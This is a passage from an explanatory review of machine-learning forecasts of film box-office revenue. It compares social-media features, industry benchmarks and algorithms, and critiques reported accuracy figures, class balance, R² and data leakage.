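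The first paper reports larger gains, of 147% with 10 test films and 204% with 40. These figures compare the baseline regression with the paper's best method, which uses Twitter data and also averages the forecasts of many regressions. They are also percentages of the smaller error, so 147% means the baseline's error was 2.47 times the best method's. Adding Twitter data alone to the same regression reduced the squared error by between 24% and 46%.

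In the first study, the gain shrank as the test set grew, because fewer films were left for training. The regression with Twitter data has 29 coefficients, and with 40 films set aside for testing, it had only 54 from which to estimate them. In forecasts of DVD and Blu-ray sales, which also used tweets posted after the cinema release, the extra features made the ordinary regression worse. Its squared error was 38% higher than the baseline's with 10 test films and almost seven times as high with 25. Informative data can harm a forecast when there are too few films to learn from.

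### How strong was the baseline?

Lehrer and Xie's gains are far larger than the modest ones Goel described, perhaps partly because their baseline used limited information. The planned number of screens was about six weeks old by the time the film opened, while the tweets ran up to the day before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fresher information, and the final screen count might have supplied part of it. The baseline also had no feature for sequels, stars or advertising. Lehrer and Xie found that sequels and seasons mattered little among the mid-budget films of the first study, which included few sequels. But the second study includes expensive films, many of which belong to franchises, so a high volume of tweets may partly indicate that a film belongs to a popular series.

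The ordinary facts were weak predictors in one of their linear models, which had an R² of 0.48 without the Twitter features and 0.83 with them, on the films used to fit it. Simonoff and Sparrow's pre-release model had a similar R², 0.446, without a budget or screen count, although it predicted the logarithm of a film's total gross. Schreiner and colleagues included the actual number of opening screens, advertising and critics' ratings, and found that 10% more tweets went with only about 2.3% more revenue. They measured an association rather than a reduction in error, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a forecaster who already knows the final screen count and the advertising budget should expect a smaller gain than the table suggests.

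The gains may also not apply to small films. Lehrer and Xie's sample has 178 films from 33 months, or about 65 a year, although they describe it as covering every film released in North America in that period. Mestyán and colleagues counted 535 films shown in the United States in 2010 alone. The 178 films averaged about 2,900 screens, so most were wide releases.

The median of the 10,001 errors describes a typical set of films, so it also gives little idea of how large the rare misses are. A random set of 10 films often contains no huge hit, but one badly missed blockbuster can dominate the squared error of a set that contains it.

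### Volume, sentiment and the "7 of 10" claim

Lehrer and Xie also ranked the features by importance, shuffling each feature's values among the films in turn and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. According to the paper's introduction, measures of tweet volume account for up to 7 of the 10 most influential features. In the rankings, however, those seven are for forecasts of DVD and Blu-ray sales, and three of them measure sentiment, not volume. For opening weekends, Twitter features take three to five of the top ten places, depending on the algorithm.

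Even that count is weaker evidence than it seems, because 10 of the 30 features in the model for opening weekends come from Twitter, and a random ranking would put about three of them in the top ten. Tweet volume can also take five places because it is split into five periods. The ranks of individual features are stronger evidence. The number of tweets in the last three days ranked first or second with all three algorithms, while the number of screens ranked first, second and fourth.

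The five counts do contain information that a single total would lose. In a linear regression with all the features, tweets in the last week before release had positive coefficients, while tweets from three to four weeks before had a large negative one. If two films get the same number of tweets in the final week, the forecast is higher for the one that had fewer earlier, so the regression is partly measuring growth. The exact coefficients are unreliable, though, because the counts for neighbouring weeks rise and fall together and a regression can't separate their effects well.

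In Lehrer and Xie's tests, adding sentiment to tweet volume lowered the squared error of the bagging method by a further 11–22%, contrary to the earlier evidence that the tone of posts before release is of little use. Sentiment without volume also reduced the error considerably. But the sentiment scores hardly varied between films, with an average of about 74 and a standard deviation of about 3, and none of the sentiment features had a significant effect on opening revenue in a linear regression without volume. It is unclear why sentiment helped the bagging method. Schreiner and colleagues used almost twice as many films and found no effect, so the evidence for sentiment remains weaker than the evidence for volume.

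The Twitter data also come from a period that Lehrer and Xie chose on the advice of film consultants, because few people used Twitter earlier and automated accounts and fake reviews became common later. To get the same gain today, a studio would first have to separate real viewers from bots, and Lehrer and Xie don't estimate how much less useful the data would be if it couldn't.

### Facebook compared with Twitter

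Most studies of social media use one platform, so they can't show whether their results depend on that choice. *Harnessing the Power of Social Media in Predictive Analytics* (Bogaert, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Ghent University, compares film forecasts from Facebook and Twitter data. It divides the data into three types: the popularity of a film's official page, the company's posts there, and users' posts and comments. Bogaert trained each of seven algorithms, from linear regression to neural networks, on half of the films and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, and repeated this for five random divisions. Using several algorithms makes it less likely that one platform gives better forecasts only because it suits a particular method.

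Facebook data predicted film sales significantly better than Twitter data. One possible reason is Facebook's reach, as it had more than two billion users at the time. A later article, *Box office sales and social media*, reports that data from the two platforms significantly improve traditional box-office models, meaning that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small.

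Bogaert also found that users' posts did not significantly improve predictions already based on page popularity and the company's posts. Users' opinions may still be relevant, but people who comment on a film's page often follow it too, so the number of followers may already reflect most of the interest shown in the comments. This helps studios because counting followers takes much less work than collecting and classifying thousands of comments, but the count has to come from before the release.

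Other comparisons favour different platforms. Baek and colleagues compared Twitter, YouTube, Yahoo! Movies and blogs, and found that Twitter was the most influential early in a film's release, while Yahoo! Movies and blogs mattered more later. Platform rankings from the 2010s are a poor guide to the 2020s because people move between platforms.

### What the public can know in advance

Social media predict some events much better than others. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), a review of about ten years of research, attributes part of the difference to what users know. One group used social media to predict the times of football matches to within eight hours, up to six days ahead. Another used tweets to predict the winners of matches at the 2014 World Cup and, in the early rounds, did no better than chance. Fans know when they are going to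 a match but have no special knowledge of who will win.

Counts of posts about a film predict its revenue partly because revenue is the sum of many people's decisions to buy a ticket, and those people know their own plans. But people who post are only a sample of the audience, and Phillips and colleagues note that social media use varies with age, culture, income, gender and race. Parents of small children, for example, may buy many tickets to a family film but post very little about it.

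According to the review, there is also little agreement on how to evaluate forecasts, and restrictions on sharing data make exact replication almost impossible. Without a common baseline, gains from different studies can't be compared directly. Lehrer and Xie's 67% and Goel's modest gains may both be correct for the films and baselines they used.

### Forecasts the industry already has

In the last weeks before release, studios and cinema owners can draw on prediction markets, surveys of filmgoers and advance ticket sales. Each of these also measures demand directly, so a consumer-data model should be compared with them rather than with a regression on genre and budget.

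The Hollywood Stock Exchange is a play-money market in which a share in a film eventually pays the film's gross in its first four weeks, in millions. A price of 60 therefore amounts to a forecast of $60 million. A player who expects $80 million will buy, because each share would bring a profit of 20, and this buying pushes the price up. A player who expects less than $60 million can bet on a fall. Players who are often right accumulate more play money and have more influence on later prices. For wide releases, the exchange treats the four-week gross as 2.7 times the opening weekend, so a price of 60 implies an opening of about $22 million.

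The market is a demanding benchmark because its players can see the trailers, the planned number of screens, the online buzz and the trade press. Consumer data improve on the price only if the players have overlooked something. Asur and Huberman's regression on tweets fitted their 24 films slightly better than their regression on market prices, but they never combined the two. To find out whether tweets contain information that the price lacks, they would have had to test a combined regression on other films.

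In the weeks before a film's release, research companies that do audience tracking ask filmgoers whether they have heard of it, whether they want to see it and whether it would be their first choice. They break the answers down by age and gender, then estimate the film's opening revenue by comparing the answers with those for similar earlier films. If interest matches that for a film that opened to $50 million, the first estimate will be close to $50 million. The method works badly when no earlier film is a good match, or when much of the audience is hard to survey, as children are.

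Forecasts can miss widely in both directions. Before *A Minecraft Movie* opened in April 2025, press forecasts for its opening weekend in the United States and Canada were around $70–80 million, and it took about $163 million. *Tron: Ares*, released that October, opened to about $33 million after forecasts of more than $40 million. These two films were picked for their misses, so they don't show how accurate tracking surveys are on average. Measuring that would mean collecting the forecasts for every wide release, all made the same number of days ahead, and comparing their errors with those of a simple baseline. Outsiders can't easily do this because studios pay for the surveys and keep the full results private. The public usually sees only a range in the press, which may reflect the studio's own attempt to keep expectations low.

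Advance ticket sales are the most direct evidence of demand, because people have already paid. A forecaster divides the sales so far by the share of the opening weekend that similar films had sold at the same point. Suppose a film has sold $10 million of tickets three days before it opens. If similar films had sold 20% of their opening weekend by then, the forecast is $50 million, but if they had sold 40%, it is $25 million. The choice of similar films therefore matters as much as the sales figure. Fans of a long-running series tend to buy early, while families often decide on the day, so the same advance sales can imply a larger opening for a family film than for a film in such a series.

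**Real-money markets.** Some betting exchanges, such as Polymarket, offer contracts on a film's opening weekend. Each contract pays $1 if revenue falls in a given band, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give to that band. Suppose contracts cost 20 cents for an opening below $40 million, 50 cents for $40–60 million and 30 cents for anything higher. Taking $30 million, $50 million and $75 million as typical values for the three bands, the forecast is

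0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 75 = $53.5 million

The prices also show how uncertain the traders are, which a single-number forecast does not. But when there are few traders, one large bet can move a price a lot. An earlier attempt at such markets in the United States ended in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act banned futures trading on box-office receipts just as two companies were preparing to offer it, so there is no long record of American film futures to compare with statistical models.

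Neither Lehrer and Xie nor Kulkarni included tracking surveys, advance sales or market prices in a baseline, so their results don't show whether tweets or searches would improve the forecast a studio already has in the final week. The two kinds of data probably overlap a lot, because a person who tweets about a film may also tell a survey that they want to see it and buy a ticket in advance. Consumer data are likely to be more useful to those without the surveys or sales figures, such as small distributors and outside analysts, and to a studio two months before release, when tickets aren't yet on sale and the surveys haven't begun.

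## The learning algorithms and how much they matter

Researchers can give the same budgets, screen counts and tweets to many algorithms, and many papers compare several. A hypothetical action sequel that cost $50 million and will open on 3,000 screens can illustrate how the main kinds work.

### Regression

A linear regression on the logarithm of revenue starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each feature. The computer chooses these amounts to minimize the squared errors on past films. Suppose the regression forecasts $30 million, or 7.477 on the base-10 log scale, for an action film that cost $25 million and isn't a sequel. With Dey's coefficients from *Predicting Gross Movie Revenue*, doubling the budget to $50 million adds 0.166, and making the film a sequel adds 0.161. The forecast rises to 7.804, or about $64 million.

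Such a formula makes the effect of each feature easy to read, but it multiplies the forecast for every sequel by the same factor, whether the film is horror or a cartoon, unless the researcher adds a separate term for each combination. With 21 features there are 210 possible pairs, far too many to estimate from a few hundred films.

Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are related methods for forecasting a film's revenue band. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the film's features into a probability. Researchers can fit one formula for each band and choose the band with the highest probability. Linear discriminant analysis finds weighted sums of the features that separate the bands as widely as possible relative to the spread of films within each band.

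### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts past films into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, the algorithm tries every feature and every cut-off point and keeps the question that most reduces the squared error. Lehrer and Xie give the rule as

reduction = SSR(whole group) − SSR(first part) − SSR(second part)

where SSR is the sum of the squared differences between each film's revenue and the average of its group. Suppose the first question is whether a film opens on more than 2,500 screens, and four past films share the answer "yes" with the invented film. They grossed $20, $30, $70 and $80 million, so their average is $50 million and their SSR is 2,600. The two higher-grossing films were sequels and the other two were not. Splitting the group on sequel status gives two parts with an SSR of 50 each, a reduction of 2,500. If a split on budget would instead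 pair the $20 million film with the $70 million one, and the $30 million film with the $80 million one, the reduction would be only 100. The algorithm therefore splits on sequel status, and the forecast for the invented film is the average of the two sequels, $75 million.

The tree applies the sequel question only to films with many screens, so it uses a combination of features that nobody had to specify. But it gives the same $75 million forecast to every film in the final group, whether it cost $30 million or $200 million. With so few films in each group, one unusual hit can also change the forecast or the questions.

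A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the forecasts of many trees. If five trees forecast $75, $55, $80, $65 and $75 million for the invented film, the forest forecasts $70 million. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the past films, in which some films appear more than once and others not at all. Each split considers only a random selection of the features. Otherwise, a strong feature such as the number of screens would be the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would make similar mistakes. Bagging, the method behind Lehrer and Xie's Twitter results, also resamples the films but considers all the features at each split.

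Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. The forecast starts at $50 million, the average for the four past films, which is too low for the sequels by an average of $25 million. The first small tree predicts this error, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of the correction, say a tenth, to avoid overreacting to a few films. This raises the forecast for the invented film to $52.5 million. The second tree predicts the remaining error of $22.5 million and raises the forecast to $54.75 million. After 20 rounds, the forecast reaches about $72 million. In practice, later trees would also use other features.

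Adaptive boosting, an older form of boosting, gives more weight to films that earlier trees put in the wrong band. This helps with difficult but ordinary films, though it can also make the algorithm concentrate on freak hits that no feature explains.

### Neural networks and voting

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Older networks usually do this with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the sum.

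For the invented film, the sequel input is 1. If 4,000 screens is the maximum, the screen input is 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75. A unit with weights of 1.2 and 2.0 and a constant of −1.7 has a sum of 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.7 = 1.0 and an output of 0.73. For a non-sequel on the same number of screens, the output is 0.45. Other units combine the inputs differently, and a second layer combines their outputs, so the network can learn that being a sequel matters more for some films than for others. The last layer has one unit for each revenue band, and the forecast is the band with the highest output.

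Training starts from random weights. The algorithm compares the network's output with the band a past film reached, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The computer repeats this procedure, called back-propagation, many times over all the training films.

Researchers can also combine several models' forecasts by majority vote. Linear regression forecasts $64 million for the invented film, which falls in the $40–65 million band, but the single tree, the random forest and gradient boosting all put it in the $65–100 million band, so the combined forecast is the higher band. Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. Here three of the four models use trees and learned from the same past films, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated forecasts.

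### Sharda and Delen's nine bands

In *Predicting box-office success of motion pictures with neural networks* (2006), Ramesh Sharda and Dursun Delen of Oklahoma State University introduced the approach of forecasting a film's revenue band. They used 834 films released from 1998 to 2002 and seven inputs: age rating, competition, star value, genre, technical effects, sequel status and the number of opening screens.

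Henry, Sharda and Delen (2007), in *Using Neural Networks to Forecast Box Office Success*, describe how the researchers coded these inputs. For example, June and November counted as months of high competition, and May, July and December as medium. The researchers rated star value and technical effects as high, medium or low, partly from their own knowledge of films. Someone who rates a film after its release may already know how well it sold. In the 2007 paper, Henry, Sharda and Delen raised the star value of *The Bourne Identity* and the technical effects rating of *Spider-Man*, both 2002 hits, because they considered the original ratings errors.

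These ratings and the other features made up the network's 26 inputs. It had two hidden layers and one output for each of nine bands of box-office gross. The lowest band covered films that grossed under $1 million, and the highest covered those above $200 million. The seven bands between them had upper limits of $10, $20, $40, $65, $100, $150 and $200 million.

In 10-fold cross-validation, the network put 36.9% of films in the right band and 75.2% within one band of it. Each band held between 89 and 101 films, but a normal year's releases include far more small films than blockbusters, so the sample didn't have the mix of films a forecaster would usually face.

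Accuracy varied widely between bands. The network correctly placed 55 of the 97 films that grossed $40–65 million, but only 20 of the 92 that grossed $150–200 million. It put 43 of the 91 blockbusters in the top band and 16 in the next one down, but nine in the $20–40 million band and two among the flops. An investor would care much more about errors that large than about a film placed one band too low, but exact-class accuracy counts them equally.

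The published accuracy applies to a forecast made near a film's opening, because the number of opening screens isn't known when a studio is deciding whether to make the film. In the university's announcement, *OSU software predicts a movie's fate before its release* (2005), Sharda said that the variables are usually available at that stage, but this is roughly true of only the other six.

Sharda and Delen reported that their network predicted much better than the other methods they tried. Study notes on the paper, Coggle's *Predicting Box-Office Success of Motion Pictures with Neural Networks*, list exact-class accuracies of 31.2% for a decision tree, 30.2% for logistic regression and 29.3% for discriminant analysis. The network's lead over the tree is 5.7 percentage points, or about 48 of the 834 films. The researchers gave the network an advantage by choosing its structure after extensive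 experiments on the problem. If the test films influenced that choice, the network's score is somewhat too high.

The two researchers repeated the comparison on 386 films from 2009–2010 in *Forecasting Financial Success of Hollywood Movies* (2012). The neural network again came first, followed by decision trees and logistic regression. Ensembles that combined the models by voting did about as well as the best single model, but their accuracy varied much less between the ten parts of the test. A studio that has to rely on one model may prefer this consistency to a slightly higher average.

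*Forecasting box office revenue of movies with BP neural network* (Zhang, Luo and Yang, 2009) used a back-propagation network to sort films into six revenue bands. The network placed 47.9% of films in the correct band and 82.9% in the correct band or an adjacent one, according to *Predicting Movie Success with Machine Learning Techniques* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2018).

### The 94.1% network

Ghiassi, Lio and Moon reported much higher accuracy in 2015 with a dynamic neural network. The training algorithm adds layers one at a time until the error is small enough, so the researcher doesn't have to fix the network's size in advance. Shahid and Islam list the model's accuracy as 94.1% and its inputs as age rating, advertising spending before release, number of screens, production budget, running time, season and sequel status.

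The high accuracy may come more from the inputs than from the network. Sharda and Delen had no data on budgets or advertising spending, and adding advertising also sharply reduced the errors in Kulkarni's much simpler model. Studios decide how much to advertise after seeing the finished film and audience surveys, so the advertising budget partly reflects the studio's forecast, just as the screen count reflects the cinemas' forecast.

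Ghiassi and colleagues presented the model as a tool for pre-production, before filming starts, but at that stage a studio can only guess how much it will spend on advertising and how many screens it will get. Shahid and Islam classify it as a post-production forecast. Their table doesn't give the number of films, the number of revenue bands or the type of test, and 94.1% accuracy is much harder to reach with nine bands than with two. The figure therefore doesn't show that a dynamic network is better than other algorithms.

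### Seven algorithms on the same films

Lee and colleagues compared seven algorithms using the same features and the same kind of test. They started with the 400 most-watched films, Korean and foreign, released in South Korea from late October 2012 to the end of 2014, and kept the 375 with complete data. They sorted these films into six bands by tickets sold, from fewer than 100,000 to more than 4 million (about $26.7 million in revenue).

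They used 21 features, 16 of which were genres. The others were sequel status, the number of screenings on the opening day, comments about the film on the Korean website Naver before release, blog posts that mentioned its stars, and a "transmedia" feature. They counted screenings instead of screens because a cinema can show a 100-minute film more often in a day than a 144-minute one. The transmedia feature is 1 if the story comes from a television series, novel or comic, and 0 otherwise. They reasoned that people who know a story from another medium may want to see the film too.

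The researchers trained each algorithm on a random 80% of the films and tested it on the other 75. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten repeats and, for exact-class accuracy, the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Exact class | Standard deviation | Within one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 55.1% | 3.5 | 88.3% |
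| Random forest | 53.1% | 4.9 | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 49.7% | 7.5 | 88.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.5% | 7.2 | 85.3% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 5.7 | 84.0% |
| Adaptive boosting | 40.8% | 5.0 | 86.7% |
| Support vector classifier | 28.7% | 4.8 | 58.9% |
| Voting ensemble | 58.5% | 4.4 | 88.3% |
| Voting ensemble without the transmedia feature | 53.7% | 6.8 | 89.2% |

Gradient boosting and random forest did best among the single algorithms, but their lead over logistic regression is small compared with the variation between repeats. Logistic regression scored 36.0% in the first repeat, sixth of the seven algorithms, and 61.3% in the third, the highest of the seven. A paper that reported only one of these repeats could have made it look like either a poor method or the best one. In within-one-class accuracy, logistic regression tied with gradient boosting, and every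 algorithm except the support vector classifier scored between 84.0% and 88.3%.

The neural network ranked fifth, although it had two hidden layers, like Sharda and Delen's, and the sample was almost as large as the one on which they found a neural network best in 2012. The results may differ partly because researchers spend more time adjusting the method they are interested in. These adjustments can matter as much as the type of algorithm.

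They may also explain why the support vector classifier failed. It looks for the boundary between bands that leaves the widest gap to the nearest films on either side. Because it measures distances between films, a feature that runs into the thousands, such as the number of comments, can overwhelm one that is only 0 or 1 unless the researcher puts both on the same scale. A related method did very well in Lehrer and Xie's comparison.

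### The ensemble and the transmedia feature

Lee and colleagues built an ensemble that combined the predictions of gradient boosting, random forest, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis by vote, using gradient boosting to break ties. It scored 3.4 percentage points higher than gradient boosting alone, which amounts to between two and three more films classified correctly in each test of 75. The researchers chose the four models by their scores on the same 375 films, so the ensemble's result is slightly too favourable. Voting did not improve within-one-class accuracy.

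They also credited the transmedia feature with a gain of 4.8 points, because the ensemble scored 53.7% without it. That is between three and four films per test, and the standard deviations of the two versions are 4.4 and 6.8 points. If the ten repeats were independent, the uncertainty in the gap would be

√(4.4² / 10 + 6.8² / 10) ≈ 2.6 points

The gap is a little less than twice this uncertainty, so it is at the edge of what chance could produce. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the repeats all use the same 375 films and aren't independent. Within-one-class accuracy fell by 0.9 points when the researchers added the feature.

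Lee and colleagues called the gain significant because seven of eight features in a study of students completing online courses each contributed less than 3%. That comparison doesn't show whether the gain is due to chance. Films based on well-known stories may well sell more tickets, but testing that would require more films, or trying the same feature on films from another period.

### Trees against econometric methods

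Lehrer and Xie compared about 40 versions of forecasting methods on the opening weekends of the 178 films in their Twitter study, using the same repeated random splits. Many were econometric, meaning linear regressions with a rule for choosing features, or averages of many such regressions. Single trees, bagging and random forests were on average 30–40% more accurate than the econometric methods.

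This advantage would probably be smaller compared with a regression that predicts the logarithm of revenue. Lehrer and Xie forecast dollars, so their linear regressions, unlike a tree, can't give a large film a larger increase for being a sequel. They rejected logarithms because using them can bias the estimated effects when the size of the errors varies between films, and changes where trees split.

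They then combined the two approaches. An ordinary tree gives every film in a final group the same forecast, such as the $75 million for the invented film. The hybrid fits several small regressions within each group and averages their forecasts, so a sequel that cost $150 million can get a higher forecast than one in the same group that cost $50 million. This improved accuracy by roughly another 10%.

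The best single method was least-squares support vector regression, which compares a new film with all the past films. Each past film raises or lowers the forecast by an amount that depends on how similar the two are. This method beat the trees at predicting opening weekends and DVD and Blu-ray sales, and a hybrid version that averaged several such models did about 10% better still. Lehrer and Xie attribute its success to the small sample. Each split in a tree divides the remaining films, so with fewer than 200 films there are soon too few left to split, while the support vector method can use all the films at once to fit a curved relationship.

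Linear regression without Twitter data gave the worst forecasts. Adding Twitter data to the bagging method cut the average absolute error by 36–46%, and switching from econometric methods to trees improved accuracy by about as much. In this dataset, the choice of algorithm therefore mattered about as much as the choice of features.

### Better algorithms or better features?

In most of the other evidence, features matter more than the algorithm. The accuracy of Shahid and Islam's gradient boosting varied by more than 27 percentage points depending on its features, even excluding the result that may include leaked information. Dey's linear regression became far more accurate once it included the opening week's revenue and the IMDb rating. By comparison, Lee and colleagues' best and worst algorithms, excluding the support vector classifier, differed by 14.3 points in exact-class accuracy and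 4.3 points in accuracy within one class.

*Machine Learning on Box Office Prediction and the Impact of Protagonist Gender* (Salas Pástor, 2024) compared several algorithms on films from 2012–2019 and 2022–2023. The random forest did best, predicting the exact class for 48.8% of films and coming within one class for 80.2%. The main character's gender had a statistically significant association with revenue but hardly affected the model's accuracy. Budget, the director's ranking, star power and social media ratings mattered much more. Ratings given after release probably inflate the model's accuracy.

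In practice, a forecaster chooses between collecting better data and making small improvements to an algorithm that already works reasonably well. A log regression and gradient boosting, both with sensible settings, are a good starting point. If the two give similar results, a third algorithm is unlikely to help as much as a reliable figure for advertising spending or an up-to-date screen count. If gradient boosting does much better, the regression has probably missed combinations of features that matter.

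Decision trees suit the small tables of films that most of these studies use. Film features mix yes-or-no facts, counts and dollar amounts that range from thousands to hundreds of millions. A tree uses only the order of a feature's values, so a film with ten times as many tweets as any other doesn't distort the splits. Trees also find thresholds and combinations of features that the modeler hasn't specified, and averaging many trees reduces the effect of any one unusual film.

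A neural network can learn the same patterns, but it usually needs more films. A small network with Lee and colleagues' 21 inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each and six outputs would have 396 weights, but they had only 300 films to train it on. A network with more weights than films can easily memorise the results of individual films, so researchers have to limit its training. Networks become more competitive when they have tens of thousands of films to train on, or when they are first trained on other material, as the pretrained models for scripts and posters are.

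A random forest also can't forecast more than the highest revenue in its training data, because each of its trees forecasts an average of past revenues. If the biggest film in the training set grossed $600 million, the forecast for a new film can't exceed $600 million, however large its budget and however many people are searching for it. A linear regression can forecast more, but the training data can't show whether its formula still holds at those revenues.

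## What the reported accuracy figures mean

Lee and colleagues compared their ensemble's exact-class accuracy of 58.5% with Sharda and Delen's 36.9% and counted the 21.6-percentage-point gap as an improvement. But they sorted films into six bands, while Sharda and Delen used nine. With six bands, a random guess picks the right band 17% of the time and lands within one band of it up to half the time. With nine, those rates fall to 11% and up to a third. The films also came from different countries and decades.

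Features that give high accuracy in one paper can do poorly on other films. Shahid and Islam list earlier accuracies of 85% for Ahmed and colleagues, 79.2% for Gao and colleagues and 73% for Lash and Zhao. They then trained gradient boosting with each group's features on their own 5,019 films. Gao's features scored highest, at 84.1%, while Lash and Zhao's reached 80.4% and Ahmed's fell to 56.7%. The change of algorithm may explain some of that drop, since Ahmed and colleagues had combined several models by vote.

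The word "accuracy" can mean different things. *Movie Revenue Prediction Using Machine Learning Models* (Udandarao and Gupta, 2024) reports a "testing accuracy" of 82.42% for its best model, but this is an R² of 0.8242, not the share of correct forecasts.

The table lists the main results. The forecast date is the earliest date when a forecaster would have every input, which is often later than the date the researchers had in mind.

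| Study | Target | Forecast date | Films | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonoff and Sparrow | Domestic gross, logarithm | Before release | 311 from 1998 | Same films as the fit | R² 0.446 |
| Sharda and Delen | Gross, nine bands | Last weeks before release | 834 from 1998–2002 | 10-fold cross-validation | 36.9% exact, 75.2% within one |
| Eliashberg and colleagues (2007) | ROI above or below the median | After release (viewers' plot summaries) | 281 from 2001–2004 | Random split | 61.7% correct |
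| Asur and Huberman | Opening weekend, dollars | Day before release | 24 wide releases, 2009–2010 | Same films as the fit | Adjusted R² 0.973 |
| Mestyán and colleagues | Opening weekend, dollars | Last weeks before release | 312 from 2010 with a Wikipedia page | 10-fold cross-validation | R² 0.77 |
| Google | Opening weekend | Day before release | 99 top films of 2012 | No results for other films | R² 0.92 |
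| Lash and Zhao | Success or failure, by ROI (at least 24%) or by profit (at least $7.3 million) | Before production | 2,506 outside franchises, 2000–2010 | 10-fold cross-validation | 83.4% correct by ROI, 90.4% by profit |
| Dey | Domestic gross, logarithm | Before production | 769 that grossed at least $1 million, 2010–2015 | Separate test films | R² 0.468 |
| Lee and colleagues | Tickets sold, six bands | Opening day | 375 of the top 400 in South Korea, 2012–2014 | Ten random splits | 58.5% exact, 88.3% within one |
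| Lehrer and Xie (2018) | Opening weekend, dollars | Day before release | 178 from 2010–2013 | Repeated random splits | Tweets cut the average miss by 36–46% |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Worldwide gross, ten bands | Planning stage | 4,170 | Separate test films | 28.7% exact, 59.7% within one |
| Shahid and Islam | ROI, three classes | Before production, if no input leaks | 5,019 with complete data | Time-ordered split | 92.4% correct |
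| Udandarao and Gupta | Gross | After release (IMDb votes) | 5,422 with a known budget and gross | Random split | R² 0.824 |
| Chao and colleagues | Gross, logarithm | After release (fans' keywords) | 35,794 from 1920–2022 | Random split | Typical miss of about six times |
| Xie | Opening weekend of at least half the budget, yes or no | After release (user reviews) | 5,840 from 2004–2024 | Random split | 96.2% correct |

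No two rows share the same target, forecast date, kind of film and measure, so a higher number in the last column doesn't mean a better model.

### Revenue bands and class balance

Accuracy measured by revenue bands does not show how far off a forecast was. One of Sharda and Delen's bands runs from $100 million to $150 million, so a forecast of $101 million for a film that earns $149 million counts as correct. Another boundary lies at $65 million, so a forecast of $64 million for a film that earns $66 million counts as wrong. The band from $1 million to $10 million covers a tenfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Oklahoma State University nevertheless wrote in its announcement that the model can predict "exactly how much revenue a movie will generate 37% of the time".

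Within-one-class accuracy has the same weakness. A forecast of $1.5 million counts as correct if the film earns $19 million, almost 13 times as much, because the two amounts fall in adjacent bands. But a forecast of $39 million counts as wrong if the film earns $66 million, only 1.7 times as much, because those amounts are two bands apart.

Accuracy also depends on how many films each band contains. If 60% of films are in the lowest band, a model that always predicts "flop" scores 60% and never finds a hit. Lee and colleagues left out all films below the top 400 because every one of them was a flop and including them would have caused a "spurious improvement". If they had added 400 of these films and their model had classified them all correctly, its accuracy would have risen from 58.5% to about 80%, with no better forecasts for the original films.

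Sharda and Delen put about the same number of films in each band, so their results overstate how reliable a forecast of a hit would be in an ordinary year. Their network put 43 of the 91 blockbusters in the top band. If it also put 20 of the other 743 films there, 68% of its blockbuster forecasts would be right. In a year with 500 films and ten blockbusters, the same rates would give about five correct blockbuster forecasts and 13 false ones, so only about a quarter would be right.

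Two simple checks help in interpreting an accuracy figure. One is to compare it with the share of films in the largest band. The other is to calculate the share of correct forecasts in each band and average these shares. With nine bands, always predicting "flop" then scores only 11%, however many films flop.

### R² and percentage errors

An R² calculated in dollars mostly reflects how well a model predicts a few blockbusters. Suppose nine films earn $10 million each and a tenth earns $500 million. A model forecasts $30 million for each of the nine and $450 million for the tenth. Its forecasts for nine of the ten films are triple the actual revenue, but its R² is 0.97, because the squared errors on the small films are tiny compared with the squared gap between $500 million and the average. On the logarithm of revenue, the same forecasts have an R² of 0.21.

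R² also depends on how much the films in the sample differ in revenue. A model with a typical base-10 log error of 0.4 misses by a factor of about 2.5. If the logarithms of revenue in the sample have a standard deviation of 1, its R² is 1 − 0.4² / 1² = 0.84. If the sample contains only wide releases and the standard deviation is 0.6, its R² is 1 − 0.4² / 0.6² = 0.56. The forecasts are equally good in both cases, so researchers can raise R² by including many tiny releases.

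The same models can rank differently depending on the accuracy measure. Among the five tree-based models that Udandarao and Gupta tested, gradient boosting had the highest R² (0.824) but also the highest average percentage error (5.69%). A single decision tree had the lowest R² (0.695) and the lowest error (4.60%).

These percentages are much too small to be errors in dollars. They probably apply to the natural logarithm of the gross, since Udandarao and Gupta converted revenue to logarithms. For a film that earns $50 million, the logarithm is about 17.7, so a 5.69% error in it puts the forecast off by a factor of about 2.7.

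### Inputs from the future

Leakage often enters through data that look like ordinary facts about a film. IMDb votes are a common example. People mostly rate a film after seeing it, so the number of votes partly measures how many tickets it sold. Udandarao and Gupta found that votes were the second most informative feature after the budget. They also built a tool in which producers enter the number of votes for their upcoming film, which would have few or none. Kawade (2025), in *Predicting Box Office Success with Advanced Regression Techniques*, found that votes were the strongest predictor, with 26.7% of the total feature importance.

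Popularity scores can also contain information from after a film's release. In *Analyzing the Impact of Release Season and Production Budget on Movie Revenue* (2026), a popularity score ranked second after the budget and changed the revenue forecast by about $25 million on average. The researchers took this as a sign that attention before release matters, but that follows only if they recorded the scores before the films came out. Websites such as The Movie Database keep updating their scores, so a score downloaded years later may be high because the film was a hit.

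User reviews leaked the answer more directly in Xie's study, which counts a film as a success if its opening weekend brings in at least half its budget. A GPT model scored each review, and its prompt included the film's opening-weekend revenue, worldwide gross and ROI, which Xie defines as opening-weekend revenue divided by budget. The prompt therefore contained the answer, and the forecasting network used the resulting scores as inputs. Without them, accuracy fell from 96% to 73%. Xie prepared the data using only the training films, but this can't remove an answer that is already in the inputs.

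Xie's epidemic features also come from after the release. The two rates are

β = people who commented in the first week / all comments

γ = negative reviewers in the first week / all comments

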